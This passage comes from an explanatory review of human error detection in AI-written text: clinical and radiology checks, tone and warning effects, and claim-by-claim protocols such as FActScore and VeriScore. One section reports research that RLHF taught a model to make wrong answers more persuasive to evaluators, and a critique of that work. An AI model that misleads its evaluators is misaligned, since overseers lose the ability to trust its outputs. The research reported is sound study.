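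In *RadMatch* (2026), a test set for automatic graders of radiology reports, radiologists came closer to a full search for errors. Two of four board-certified radiologists read each report and logged the errors they found, without knowing how many the researchers had planted.

| Errors injected in the report | Average number logged per reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

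The radiologists raised few false alarms, logging three errors in 32 readings of reports with no injected errors. If nearly all the errors they logged in the most heavily altered reports were injected, they found between 60% and 84% of the injected errors in those reports. This estimate is rough because a radiologist could have split one injected error into two entries or logged an error that had not been injected.

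The researchers intended every injected error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. This disagreement complicates any experiment in which checkers edit a text instead of listing its errors, because they may leave in an error they noticed but considered harmless. That explanation is unlikely for an error as serious as a missed case of ketoacidosis.

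Human review also worked well in a study of speech recognition, an older technology, where it reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), cites the study. Misheard words may be easier to catch than a language model's inventions because they often make no sense in context. But some read smoothly, as when one system turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into a minimum of ten minutes.

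### Searching for omissions

Fox and colleagues report that physicians in the patient-message experiment caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions may be especially hard for reviewers to find, but these results don't support a large difference. However, the experiment used only four faulty drafts, so the comparison depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

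In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians checked AI summaries specifically for omissions. They compared the summaries with the source documents, highlighted important content that was missing and edited the summaries. In the 38 reviews without AI assistance, they found an average of 50.4% of the omissions and spent 11.4 minutes on each review.

The answer key probably makes their performance look worse than it was. The researchers used GPT-5, a language model, to label which source sentences were important and missing from the summary. On a separate sample, they compared its labels with those of two clinicians using F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly. For doctor-patient conversations, the model's average F1 with the clinicians was 0.66, and the clinicians' F1 with each other was 0.72. For hospital records, the scores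 were 0.80 and 0.85. Some of the "missed" omissions were therefore sentences that a clinician might reasonably have left out.

Clinicians also had a large number of omissions to find. The hospital records averaged 115 sentences, and the answer key listed almost half of them, about 56 per record, as omissions. A clinician who found half of the omissions would have highlighted 28 sentences, which few people reviewing a summary at work would do. Adding all 56 sentences to the summary would also largely defeat its purpose.

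### What the tasks asked of people

The experiments in which people checked a text differ in what the checkers had to do and in how often they encountered an error.

| Text | Task | Frequency of errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | Judge each sampled claim against the literature | About two in five sampled claims | Specialists caught 53–72% of planted errors |
| Replies to patients | Edit and send a draft | 4 of 18 drafts | 25–35% of physicians fixed each error |
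| Discharge notes | Edit drafts for cases already written up by hand | 1 invention in 50 drafts | 5 of 6 physicians removed it |
| Radiology reports | Log every error | 0 to 7 planted errors per report | Radiologists caught roughly 60–84% in the most heavily altered reports |
| Clinical summaries | Highlight important missing content | About 6 omissions per conversation, 56 per hospital record | Clinicians found 50% of omissions |

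Physicians did worst when they could send a plausible draft unchanged. People who had to judge each claim or log every error generally caught more. This fits Baker's finding that students noticed a false statement about Ronald Reagan twice as often when she told them what kind of problem to look for. But nearly all the emergency physicians caught the invented splint, even though they were also editing drafts.

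The difference may lie in what the checker already knew. The emergency physicians had just worked through the patient's record, so a splint that nobody had applied contradicted what they remembered. To catch the ketoacidosis, a primary care physician had to diagnose it from the patient's message and compare that diagnosis with the draft. The PhD students often had to find and read a paper before they could check a claim. If so, checkers catch an error most easily when they already know the fact that exposes it, and requiring a verdict helps by making them look for that fact. No experiment here varied the task and the checker's knowledge separately, so this explanation is untested.

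Across these experiments, the time spent on a review does not indicate its quality. The emergency physicians needed about half a minute per note, while the PhD students may have spent as long as 25 minutes on a sentence and still missed at least a quarter of the planted errors. The students had a much harder task. A lawyer checking whether a cited case supports an argument would face a similar one, because the evidence is in a document the lawyer may not have read yet.

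## Experiments on tone, explanation length, warnings and training

The style of a text and any warnings attached to it also affect how many errors people report. People can report more errors because they have become more suspicious of everything, or because they have become better at telling true statements from false ones. In the 200-statement report described earlier, a checker caught 12 of the 20 errors and raised 3 false alarms. A more suspicious checker might catch 18 errors but also flag 24 correct statements, while one who was better at telling true from false might catch 18 and still flag only 3. Recall is 90% in both cases, so an experimenter who counts only the errors people catch can't tell the two effects apart.

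When people rate how likely each answer is to be right, researchers can measure discrimination with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone who lowers every rating by 20 points keeps the same AUC, because the order of the ratings does not change.

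Most of the experiments below date from 2023 and 2024 and used models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are several generations old. Those models' error rates don't show how often current systems make errors. People's reactions to confident sentences and warning labels have probably changed less, although newer models may make errors that are harder to spot.

### Confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether people report fewer errors in assertive text. The researchers had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to write authoritatively, cautiously, in complex language or in simple language, and gave no style instruction for a fifth set of texts. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the 1,500 texts, using Wikipedia or Google to check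 facts. The researchers checked a sample of 300 more carefully themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Style | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Texts with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

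The crowdworkers reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in the authoritative texts, but at more than half their rate in the cautious texts. Complexity had little effect on how often the crowdworkers reported factual errors.

However, the models wrote new texts for each style, so the facts also differed. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The percentages are also imprecise because the samples were small. Excluding refusals, about 14 of 57 authoritative texts and 6 of 48 cautious texts were faulty.

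Errors of faithfulness to the request, such as misreporting a detail from an article to be summarized, allow a fairer comparison. The rate at which the researchers found these errors was roughly steady or slightly rising, from 14.6% in the cautious texts to 15.2% in those with no style instruction and 19.3% in the authoritative ones. The crowdworkers' rates fell from 8.5% to 5.0% to 2.6%, so they reported these errors less than a third as often in the authoritative texts as in the cautious ones.

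These totals show that tone changes how readily people report errors, but not whether it changes how well they tell errors from accurate statements. Some of the crowdworkers' flags on cautious texts may have been false alarms. Another result from Hosking and colleagues suggests that one fault can make people suspect others. They showed crowdworkers some responses that a model had written for a different request, which made the responses irrelevant but no less true. Crowdworkers still marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often.

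*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compared how assertive people found a model's explanations with the model's internal certainty, which was calculated separately from the wording. The two were only weakly correlated, so a reader who trusts assertive passages and doubts hesitant ones would often doubt the wrong passages.

### Longer explanations

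*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the length of a model's explanation while keeping its answer the same. In this part of the research, 179 American adults each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, or trivia answered by GPT-4o.

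The shortest responses (median 9 words) gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Others added a short explanation (median 24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long one (median 64 to 115 words).

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and even more confident when the explanations were long. The evidence for both increases was strong, with Bayes factors of over 100 and 25. (A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size, and anything above 10 counts as strong.) But longer explanations didn't make people better at recognizing wrong answers. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, both close to chance, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference.

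Phrases expressing certainty were more useful when they matched the model's internal confidence. That confidence, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations in another part of the research reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Steyvers and colleagues then ran a simulation using only the existing ratings where the phrase fit the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model had given a low probability. In those cases, people could tell right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

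The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Those answering trivia questions were told not to look anything up. A long explanation might help a specialist tell right answers from wrong ones, because it contains more reasoning to check. The explanations were also about a paragraph long, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers miss more errors in long documents.

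### Warnings

Many AI products carry a notice that their answers may be wrong. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested such a notice on 419 American adults in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. GPT-3.5 wrote three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions: a genuine one, one with a subtle fabrication and one with a blatant fabrication. For a question whose correct answer was "white", the subtle version gave "pale violet hue", while the blatant version gave neon green and described the matter as a closely guarded secret of the world's space agencies.

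Each person saw 18 answers, six of each kind, each to a different question. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". People rated accuracy from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a fabrication as detected if its rating was 1 or 2.

| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Detected, no warning | Detected, warning |
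|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Minor fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Major fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers but not those of true ones. If it had only made people more suspicious, the ratings of true answers should have fallen too, and at an average of about 4 they were high enough to do so. So the warning seems to have helped people tell true answers from false ones.

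The warning improved detection only slightly. Of the 12 false answers each person saw, people without the warning detected 4.4 on average, and people with it detected 5.3. The warning accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings of minor fabrications and 2% of the variation in ratings of major ones. Warned participants disliked false answers more often, but were no less likely to "like" or share them.

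It is also unclear whether a standing notice would help someone checking a mostly accurate document. Two-thirds of the answers in this experiment were false, so the warning was much more warranted than it would be in a report with one error in every 50 statements. In such a report, making readers even slightly more suspicious could lead to more false alarms than additional errors found. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which warnings about misinformation reduced people's trust in authentic news. This general notice also helped less than Baker's more specific warning, though the texts and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison.

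### Training on human approval

Readers' preferences can also influence how models write. The crowdworkers who rated the quality of the texts for Hosking and colleagues tended to give more assertive texts higher scores (correlation 0.68). Developers often use ratings like these in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will approve of, then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. If people approve of convincing errors, this training could make a model's errors more convincing.

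Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. For each question, a language model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge which answer was correct. They could consult the passage but had three minutes per question, too little time for most people to read it all. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

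The evaluators judged answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. The researchers tried two reward models, one based on chatbot users' general preferences and one based on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages.

| Reward model | Measure | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| General preferences | Evaluators' judgments that were wrong | 40.8% | 48.2% |
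| General preferences | Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Task-specific judgments | Evaluators' judgments that were wrong | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Task-specific judgments | Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% | 65.1% |

Guessing would produce an error rate of 50%, so evaluators did worse than chance after the task-specific training. More than 70% of evaluators made more errors after each kind of training, so the decline wasn't due to just a few people. They also used the full three minutes in both conditions, so they don't seem to have put in less effort.

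Training the model on general preferences raised evaluators' approval of its answers by 9.4 percentage points, and task-specific training raised it by 6.0 points, while the model's accuracy barely changed. These figures can be used to separate a rise in evaluators' trust from a decline in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model was right half the time both before and after training, which is close to its actual performance, the change in approval of wrong answers equals the change in overall approval plus the change in evaluators' error rate. The change in approval of right answers equals the change in overall approval minus the change in error rate.

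With general preferences, approval of wrong answers rose by about 17 points (9.4 + 7.4) and approval of right answers by only 2 (9.4 − 7.4). With task-specific judgments, approval of wrong answers rose by about 22 points, while approval of right answers fell by about 10. Greater trust alone would have raised approval of both. The evaluators had therefore become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. (The table shows slightly larger increases in false approvals because it includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

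Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and dispute that the experiment represents ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models did not receive the passages, so these models could not reward answers for being correct. The language model received only a shortened passage during training, and in about 86–88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The language model therefore had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly.

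When they gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and made some other changes, training on general preferences raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators or retest the task-specific version. The evaluators' results still show how well people judged those particular answers, but the criticism greatly weakens the case that normal training on human approval would make errors this much harder to catch. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained to give correct answers misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on what the training rewards.

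### Summaries that change the emphasis

A summary can also mislead readers without stating anything false. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, give the example of a long customer review of a Samsung tablet. The customer praises its price, apps, speed and light weight, complains about the storage and battery, and mentions still enjoying it "most of the time", but decides to return it. GPT-3.5's summary mentions the apps and customization options, lists the faults and ends with the return. The review supports every statement in the summary, but the summary omits several of the compliments. An automatic classifier labeled the review neutral and the summary negative.

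Someone who reads only the summary cannot notice this change, because the summary does not contradict itself and the reader does not already know what this customer thought. As with an omission, the evidence is in text the reader has not seen. A suspicious reader could distrust all such summaries, but would need the original reviews to tell which ones had changed the emphasis.

The final version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) adds an experiment on buying decisions. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the originals said they would buy the product in 52.3% of cases, compared with 83.7% for those who read positive summaries. The abstract's "32% more likely" to buy seems to refer to percentage points, because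 the relative increase is about 60%. The separate 60% "hallucination rate" in the Live Science headline apparently comes from a test in which models judged whether news stories were true, not from the summaries that people read.

The size of the effect probably depends on the reviews the researchers chose, which had very positive or very negative conclusions and were not a typical sample. In the first version of the paper, Alessa and colleagues had four models summarize 1,000 electronics reviews, and the summaries changed the classifier's label in 14.5% to 34.5% of cases, depending on the model. Three models made reviews less favorable about as often as more favorable, and the fourth made them less favorable more than twice as often. Such changes would not generally push people toward buying. Participants also only said whether they would buy, without spending their own money, and a short,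 tidy summary might make a product more appealing even if it preserved the balance of the original.

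## Protocols for checking a long text claim by claim

In the experiments with planted errors, people generally caught more of them when they had to judge each claim than when they could approve a whole draft. Researchers who evaluate language models have also moved toward judging texts claim by claim, partly so that different raters would agree.

The older practice was to rate the whole text at once. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers that tested systems on summaries averaging at least 150 words, and 73% of them did not include human evaluation of the long summaries. Of the 44 that did, 37 used an overall judgment, such as a rating from 1 to 5 or a choice between two summaries, and 6 used judgments of smaller units. Only 12 reported how well their annotators agreed.

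An overall rating doesn't show where the errors are, and even a verdict on each sentence can be too coarse. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences about people contained 4.4 separate facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so they asked for a verdict on each fact. Some researchers still label whole answers, as in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), where annotators gave each of 900 AI answers a single label.

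### One paragraph, step by step

Min and colleagues reproduce a model's four-sentence biography of Mary I of England. It gives the dates of her reign, names her parents, and says she lost her place in the succession after her father's marriage to her mother ended. It ends with her half-brother becoming king in 1547 while she lived with the humiliation of illegitimacy.

The first step is decomposition, or splitting the text into atomic claims. The second is decontextualization, which means rewriting each claim so that it makes sense alone. For example, the biography refers to Henry VIII as "their father", which a checker could not interpret without the rest of the sentence. One possible result of both steps is:

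| Sentence | Claims to check | Set aside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary I was queen of England. Mary I was queen of Ireland. Mary I became queen in July 1553. Mary I reigned until her death. | – |
| 2 | Mary I was Henry VIII's daughter. Mary I was Catherine of Aragon's daughter. Catherine of Aragon was Henry VIII's first wife. | – |
| 3 | Henry VIII annulled his marriage to Catherine of Aragon. Mary I then lost her place in the line of succession. | Mary I's status was in doubt. |
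| 4 | Edward VI was Mary I's half-brother. Edward VI succeeded Henry VIII. Edward VI became king in 1547. Mary I was legally illegitimate. | Mary I felt humiliated. |

The third step is to set aside anything that nobody could usefully check. Here, one claim is too vague and another is about Mary's feelings. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) do this before splitting sentences into claims, by sorting the sentences into facts, opinions, instructions and others. In 500 Chinese answers, 2,484 of the 2,907 sentences were facts, and these produced about ten claims per answer.

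Next, the checker looks for evidence. The researchers have to decide beforehand which sources count as evidence, such as the document that a summary is based on, Wikipedia, or web search results. The checker then labels each claim. Twelve of the 13 claims about Mary are straightforward, but a strict checker could reject the one about the annulment, because it was Archbishop Thomas Cranmer who declared the marriage void. A more lenient checker would accept the claim as shorthand.

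The last step combines the labels into a score, the share of claims that the evidence supports:

score = supported claims / all claims checked.

Min and colleagues write this as

f(y) = (1/|A<sub>y</sub>|) Σ<sub>a∈A<sub>y</sub></sub> 1[a is supported by C],

where y is the text, A<sub>y</sub> is its list of claims and C is the source of evidence. The term in the sum is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A model's score is the average over all the texts it writes, leaving out requests it declines. Mary's biography scores 13/13, or 100%, with the lenient checker and 12/13, or 92%, with the strict one. A finer or coarser split would change these figures too.

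### What FActScore and VeriScore count

Min and colleagues call the share of supported claims "factual precision". It describes the text, whereas the precision and recall defined earlier describe the checker. But a high score can come from an accurate text or an inattentive checker, because someone who marked every claim as supported without reading it would give every text 100%.

In the human version of FActScore, three AI systems wrote biographies of 183 people. A language model listed the claims in each biography, annotators corrected the list, and a second group with fact-checking experience compared each claim with English Wikipedia. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and each cost about $4 to check.

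FActScore assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly meet these conditions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the formula and assumptions.

Annotators could also label a claim "irrelevant", and this label affects the scores considerably. One sentence credited the performer Ylona Garcia with appearances in three television programs, but Wikipedia supported only one of them. The annotators marked the other two appearances as unsupported, and marked the claims that those two programs were TV shows as irrelevant. They marked the remaining four of the sentence's eight claims as supported.

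The published scores count irrelevant claims in the total, so this sentence would score 50%, or 67% with irrelevant claims excluded. The search-based system PerplexityAI scored 71.5%, but would have scored about 85% without the irrelevant claims, based on the published shares of each label.

An unsupported claim may still be true. When Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people, they found support for three.

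*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapts claim-by-claim checking to texts that mix facts with advice, opinion or fiction. It extracts only verifiable claims about events or states, using the neighboring sentences to make each claim understandable on its own. It then searches Google for each claim and counts it as supported only if the results back every part of it.

VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if search results contradict it or don't settle it, so its share of unsupported claims is not an error rate. To test the method, three people judged 320 claims against search results. They found 55% supported, 42% inconclusive and 3% contradicted. One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people had encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868.

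Some claims also lose part of their meaning when a checker splits them. One text stated that winning a 1968 championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing that the victory had strengthened it.

The share of supported claims doesn't measure what a text leaves out, even when every claim is supported. Min and colleagues point out that the biography of Mary never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model can also raise its score by writing less and keeping to facts it is likely to get right.

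To discourage this, VeriScore combines precision with a target for the number of supported claims. If a text has S supported claims out of N, and the target is K, then

P = S/N, R = min(S/K, 1), F<sub>1</sub> = 2PR/(P + R).

Song, Kim and Iyyer set K to the median number of claims extracted from the models' responses to the same kind of request, which was 26 for biographies. If all 13 claims about Mary were supported, P would be 1, R would be 13/26, or 0.5, and the final score would be 0.67. But supported claims count toward K whatever they are about, so another 13 about Mary's clothes would raise the score to 1 even if the text still didn't explain her return to the succession.

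The target, K, can also differ between papers that use the method. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the checker, describes K as the median number of supported claims. This lower target could give the same text a higher score.

*LongRecall* (2025) looks for omissions directly, much as Fox and colleagues proposed for clinical notes, by checking whether the facts in a reference answer also appear in the generated one. Its researchers took about three minutes per example when they made the comparisons themselves.

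### Whether judging smaller units finds more errors

Krishna and colleagues compared the two ways of rating on 120 summaries, some written by models and some by people. The summaries covered science fiction stories from the SQuALITY collection and biomedical articles from PubMed. Three annotators rated the faithfulness of each summary as a whole. Three others judged whether each clause or similar short unit was faithful, and the summary's score was the share of units that were. The table shows how much annotators' scores for the same summary typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

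| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Clause-by-clause scores |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Smaller units may not explain the whole difference, because different people used each method and the whole-summary ratings of the stories came from an earlier project.

A smaller spread in scores does not prove that annotators found more errors. Suppose two people check a summary of 30 clauses and each flags three, with no overlap. Both score it 90%, so the spread is zero, even though they disagree about all six flagged clauses.

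Krishna and colleagues' annotators agreed more, with all three giving the same verdict on 82% of the clauses about stories and 74% of those about biomedical articles. But they could still have missed the same errors.

Tests with planted errors give better evidence of how well people detect errors. In one test, researchers changed a name or reversed the meaning in 50 clauses of human-written summaries and left another 50 unchanged. Annotators judged 93% of the clauses correctly, so they missed at most about 14% of the planted errors.

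This task was easier than most real checking because half the clauses were wrong and the changes were simple. The annotators had also passed a similar screening test, on which freelancers with professional writing experience scored about 90% and crowdworkers scored 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Nobody searched whole summaries for the same planted errors, so we can't tell from this experiment whether going clause by clause found more of them.

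*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a medical study, shows that agreement can rise while people report fewer problems. Six physicians evaluated 300 answers to patients' questions, a third written by doctors and the rest by two language models. Three physicians rated each answer, sometimes as a whole and sometimes by judging up to six of its sentences.

Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 when physicians rated whole answers to about 0.9 when they rated single sentences. The average correctness score of the doctors' answers also rose, from 0.78 to 0.99, while the models' scores rose slightly or stayed the same. Bologna and colleagues suggest that physicians rating whole answers had marked the doctors down for being brief. That is plausible, but the physicians may also have missed some errors when they saw one sentence at a time, and there was no independent list of errors to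 check this against.

The agreement statistic they used, Randolph's kappa, is also high when nearly everything receives the same label, because it assumes a fixed level of chance agreement (50% for two labels). In the earlier example of 1,000 passages, Randolph's kappa would be 0.84, compared with a Cohen's kappa of 0.16. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't show that the physicians agreed about which sentences were wrong.

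Judging sentences separately also has drawbacks. It took the physicians nearly eight minutes per answer, compared with four for a whole-answer rating. Agreement about relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, probably because a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Agreement about whether an answer communicated risks was low with both methods, perhaps because that judgment requires noticing what is missing.

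### Checking only part of a text, and highlighting the source

Researchers can save time by checking a sample. When Krishna and colleagues used only a random half of the judgments for each summary, the summaries ranked in much the same order as after a full check. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.78 and 0.89. However, the spread between annotators was 30–40% larger. Bologna and colleagues found that checking three sentences per answer gave results similar to checking six.

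Sampling works for comparing AI systems because the comparison requires only a fair estimate of how common errors are. It is much less suitable for an editor who needs to correct the text, because an editor who checks a random half of the clauses has a 50% chance of never looking at a given error.

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether highlighting relevant passages in the source would help. Annotators were 93% accurate without highlights and 92% accurate with them, even when the researchers had chosen the passages by hand. Highlights made by software reduced the median time for each of the first five clauses from 116 to 85 seconds but did not save time overall, probably because annotators were familiar with the source by the later clauses. Their high accuracy without highlights also left little room for improvement.

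In a questionnaire, five annotators who had checked the model-written summaries said that highlights helped mainly when a summary was mostly correct or copied its source closely. Incorrect clauses often had no supporting passage to highlight, so annotators had to search the whole document before rejecting them.

### Summaries of whole books

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read the books being summarized, because paying people to read a novel just to check a summary would be very expensive. Five models summarized 26 books, nearly all of them novels. Most of the books were recent, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers labeled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and quotations where they could.

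Checking all the summaries of one book cost $200 and took about 11 hours, or roughly five and a half minutes per claim, even for someone who already knew the story.

The readers marked 91% of the claims from Claude 3 Opus as faithful, compared with 69–78% for the other models, all now several generations old. Kim and colleagues analyzed 205 unfaithful claims and found that refuting half of them required indirect reasoning about the book. The book directly contradicted another 37%, such as a summary's claim of a "brief affair" between two characters who are married in the book. Another summary claimed that a character stirred up tension with a palace server. The reader had to interpret the encounter to reject that claim, so a keyword search would help much less with this kind of error.

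The lists of claims could not show omissions, but the readers also commented on each summary as a whole. In these comments, they criticized omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and in 65–85% of those by the other models. They also complained about the order of events in between a third and three-fifths of each model's summaries.

FABLES doesn't establish how many errors the readers missed. A second reader checked only 115 claims from two books and agreed with the first on 91% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.62). The readers could search the text but were not expected to reread the book. They may therefore have relied on memory and accepted some plausible inventions, just as people answer questions about Moses and the ark without noticing that the ark was Noah's.

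In a sample of 20 summaries, GPT-4's lists of claims left out 3.8% of the sentences, so the readers could not have flagged any errors in them. Most of the omitted sentences were generic statements.

### Protocols from 2025 and 2026

Recent protocols give annotators more precise rules. *FECT* (2025) covers AI-generated claims about customer service calls, and these claims often contain interpretive adjectives. Agreement between two annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.28 without guidance to 0.58 with a guideline for breaking claims down and judging the parts by linguistic criteria. As with the clause-by-clause scores, higher agreement does not necessarily mean better detection.

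*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) sets rules for the date of each verdict, the evidence, and the importance of each claim. Its 1,913 claims come from AI answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Each verdict applies to a stated date, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. Evidence must come from an approved list of 1,397 web domains, and all three annotators see the same pages.

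The annotators also mark which claims directly answer the question, because only a quarter do. When asked whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, one model wrongly said there was normally a fee, then gave the correct number to call. If every claim counted equally, an answer with only those two claims would score 50% despite getting the question wrong.

Niwa and colleagues also combine verdicts in an unusual way. If one annotator finds evidence for or against a claim and the other two answer "not enough information", the claim gets the first annotator's verdict. A majority vote would discard that evidence, but under this rule one person's misreading can also decide the label.

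Two more annotators later relabeled 50 claims, and all three factuality labels matched for 94% of them. But the new annotators were given the passage used for the original verdict, so relabeling could not reveal evidence that everyone had missed.

The final labels were 929 supported claims, 250 refuted claims and 559 without enough information, plus some that nobody could evaluate. Of the claims labeled either supported or refuted, 79% were supported. Counting claims without enough information as unsupported, as VeriScore does, lowers that share to 53%. Checking cost about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 for an average answer. In FActScore, checking an entire biography cost $4, with a single annotator labeling most of the texts.

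## How the way a text is split into claims changes the verdict

Two people who agree about every fact in a text can still score it differently if they divide it into different units. Suppose a model sums up the migraine trial in two sentences. The first is "The trial gave a new tablet to 60 adults with migraine for twelve weeks, and four people stopped because of dizziness." It makes five claims: the tablet was new, 60 people took part, they were adults with migraine, they took it for twelve weeks, and four stopped because of dizziness. Only the claim about twelve weeks is wrong. The second sentence, "Thirty-eight people had fewer attacks", makes one claim, which is true.

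A checker who scores whole sentences finds one of two correct, or 50%. A checker who scores atomic claims finds five of six correct, or 83%. Splitting one of those claims into "four people stopped" and "dizziness was the reason" raises the score to six of seven, or 86%. The sentence score is more useful to an editor who wants to know how many sentences need correcting, and the claim score is more useful to a reader who wants to know how much of the information is reliable.

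Splitting can also change a human checker's miss rate. If the list of claims includes both "the trial lasted twelve weeks" and "60 adults took the tablet for twelve weeks", and the duration is wrong, that one mistake counts as two errors, and a checker who overlooks it has two misses.

### Twenty claims or forty-three from one biography

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured these effects on biographies that each of 12 language models wrote about the same 500 people. They split the same biographies into claims in several ways. Most of the methods prompted a language model with an instruction and worked examples. Another used a parser, a program that analyzes grammar, and a language model that turned the parser's output into sentences. A small language model then compared the claims with Wikipedia to calculate FActScore, the share of claims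 that Wikipedia supports.

| Way of splitting | Claims per biography | Average FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8% |
| Original FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| Prompt from Chen and colleagues | 32.9 | 34.9% |
| Parser | 33.2 | 24.1% |
| The researchers' own prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% |

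The finest prompt produced more than twice as many claims as the coarsest, but the average scores for the prompts stayed within 2.3 percentage points of each other. The parser lowered the score much more, partly because it produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

The splitting method changed some models' scores more than it changed the averages. GPT-4's biographies scored between 51% and 56% when split with the prompts and 36% when split with the parser. GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT and an older model, Alpaca 65B, with every prompt but slightly lower than both with the parser, so a poor splitting method can change which model looks most accurate.

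The researchers also compared the splits of two sentences by hand, using three criteria. A split is coherent if every claim follows from the sentence. It has good coverage if the claims include everything the sentence asserts, and high atomicity if dividing the claims further would not be useful.

One sentence gave the date and place of Alfred Hitchcock's death and praised his "suspenseful and thrilling films". No method split the date into day, month and year, or produced a claim saying only that Hitchcock had died. Only the team's own prompt separated "suspenseful" from "thrilling". For a sentence about the mathematician John Nash, two prompts produced lists in which later claims repeated earlier ones and added a detail. An error in an early claim makes the later ones false too, and the checker can't easily tell which detail is wrong. These two prompts had different instructions but the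 same worked examples, and they split the Nash sentence identically, so the examples probably matter more than the instructions.

### Why there is no agreed meaning of "atomic"

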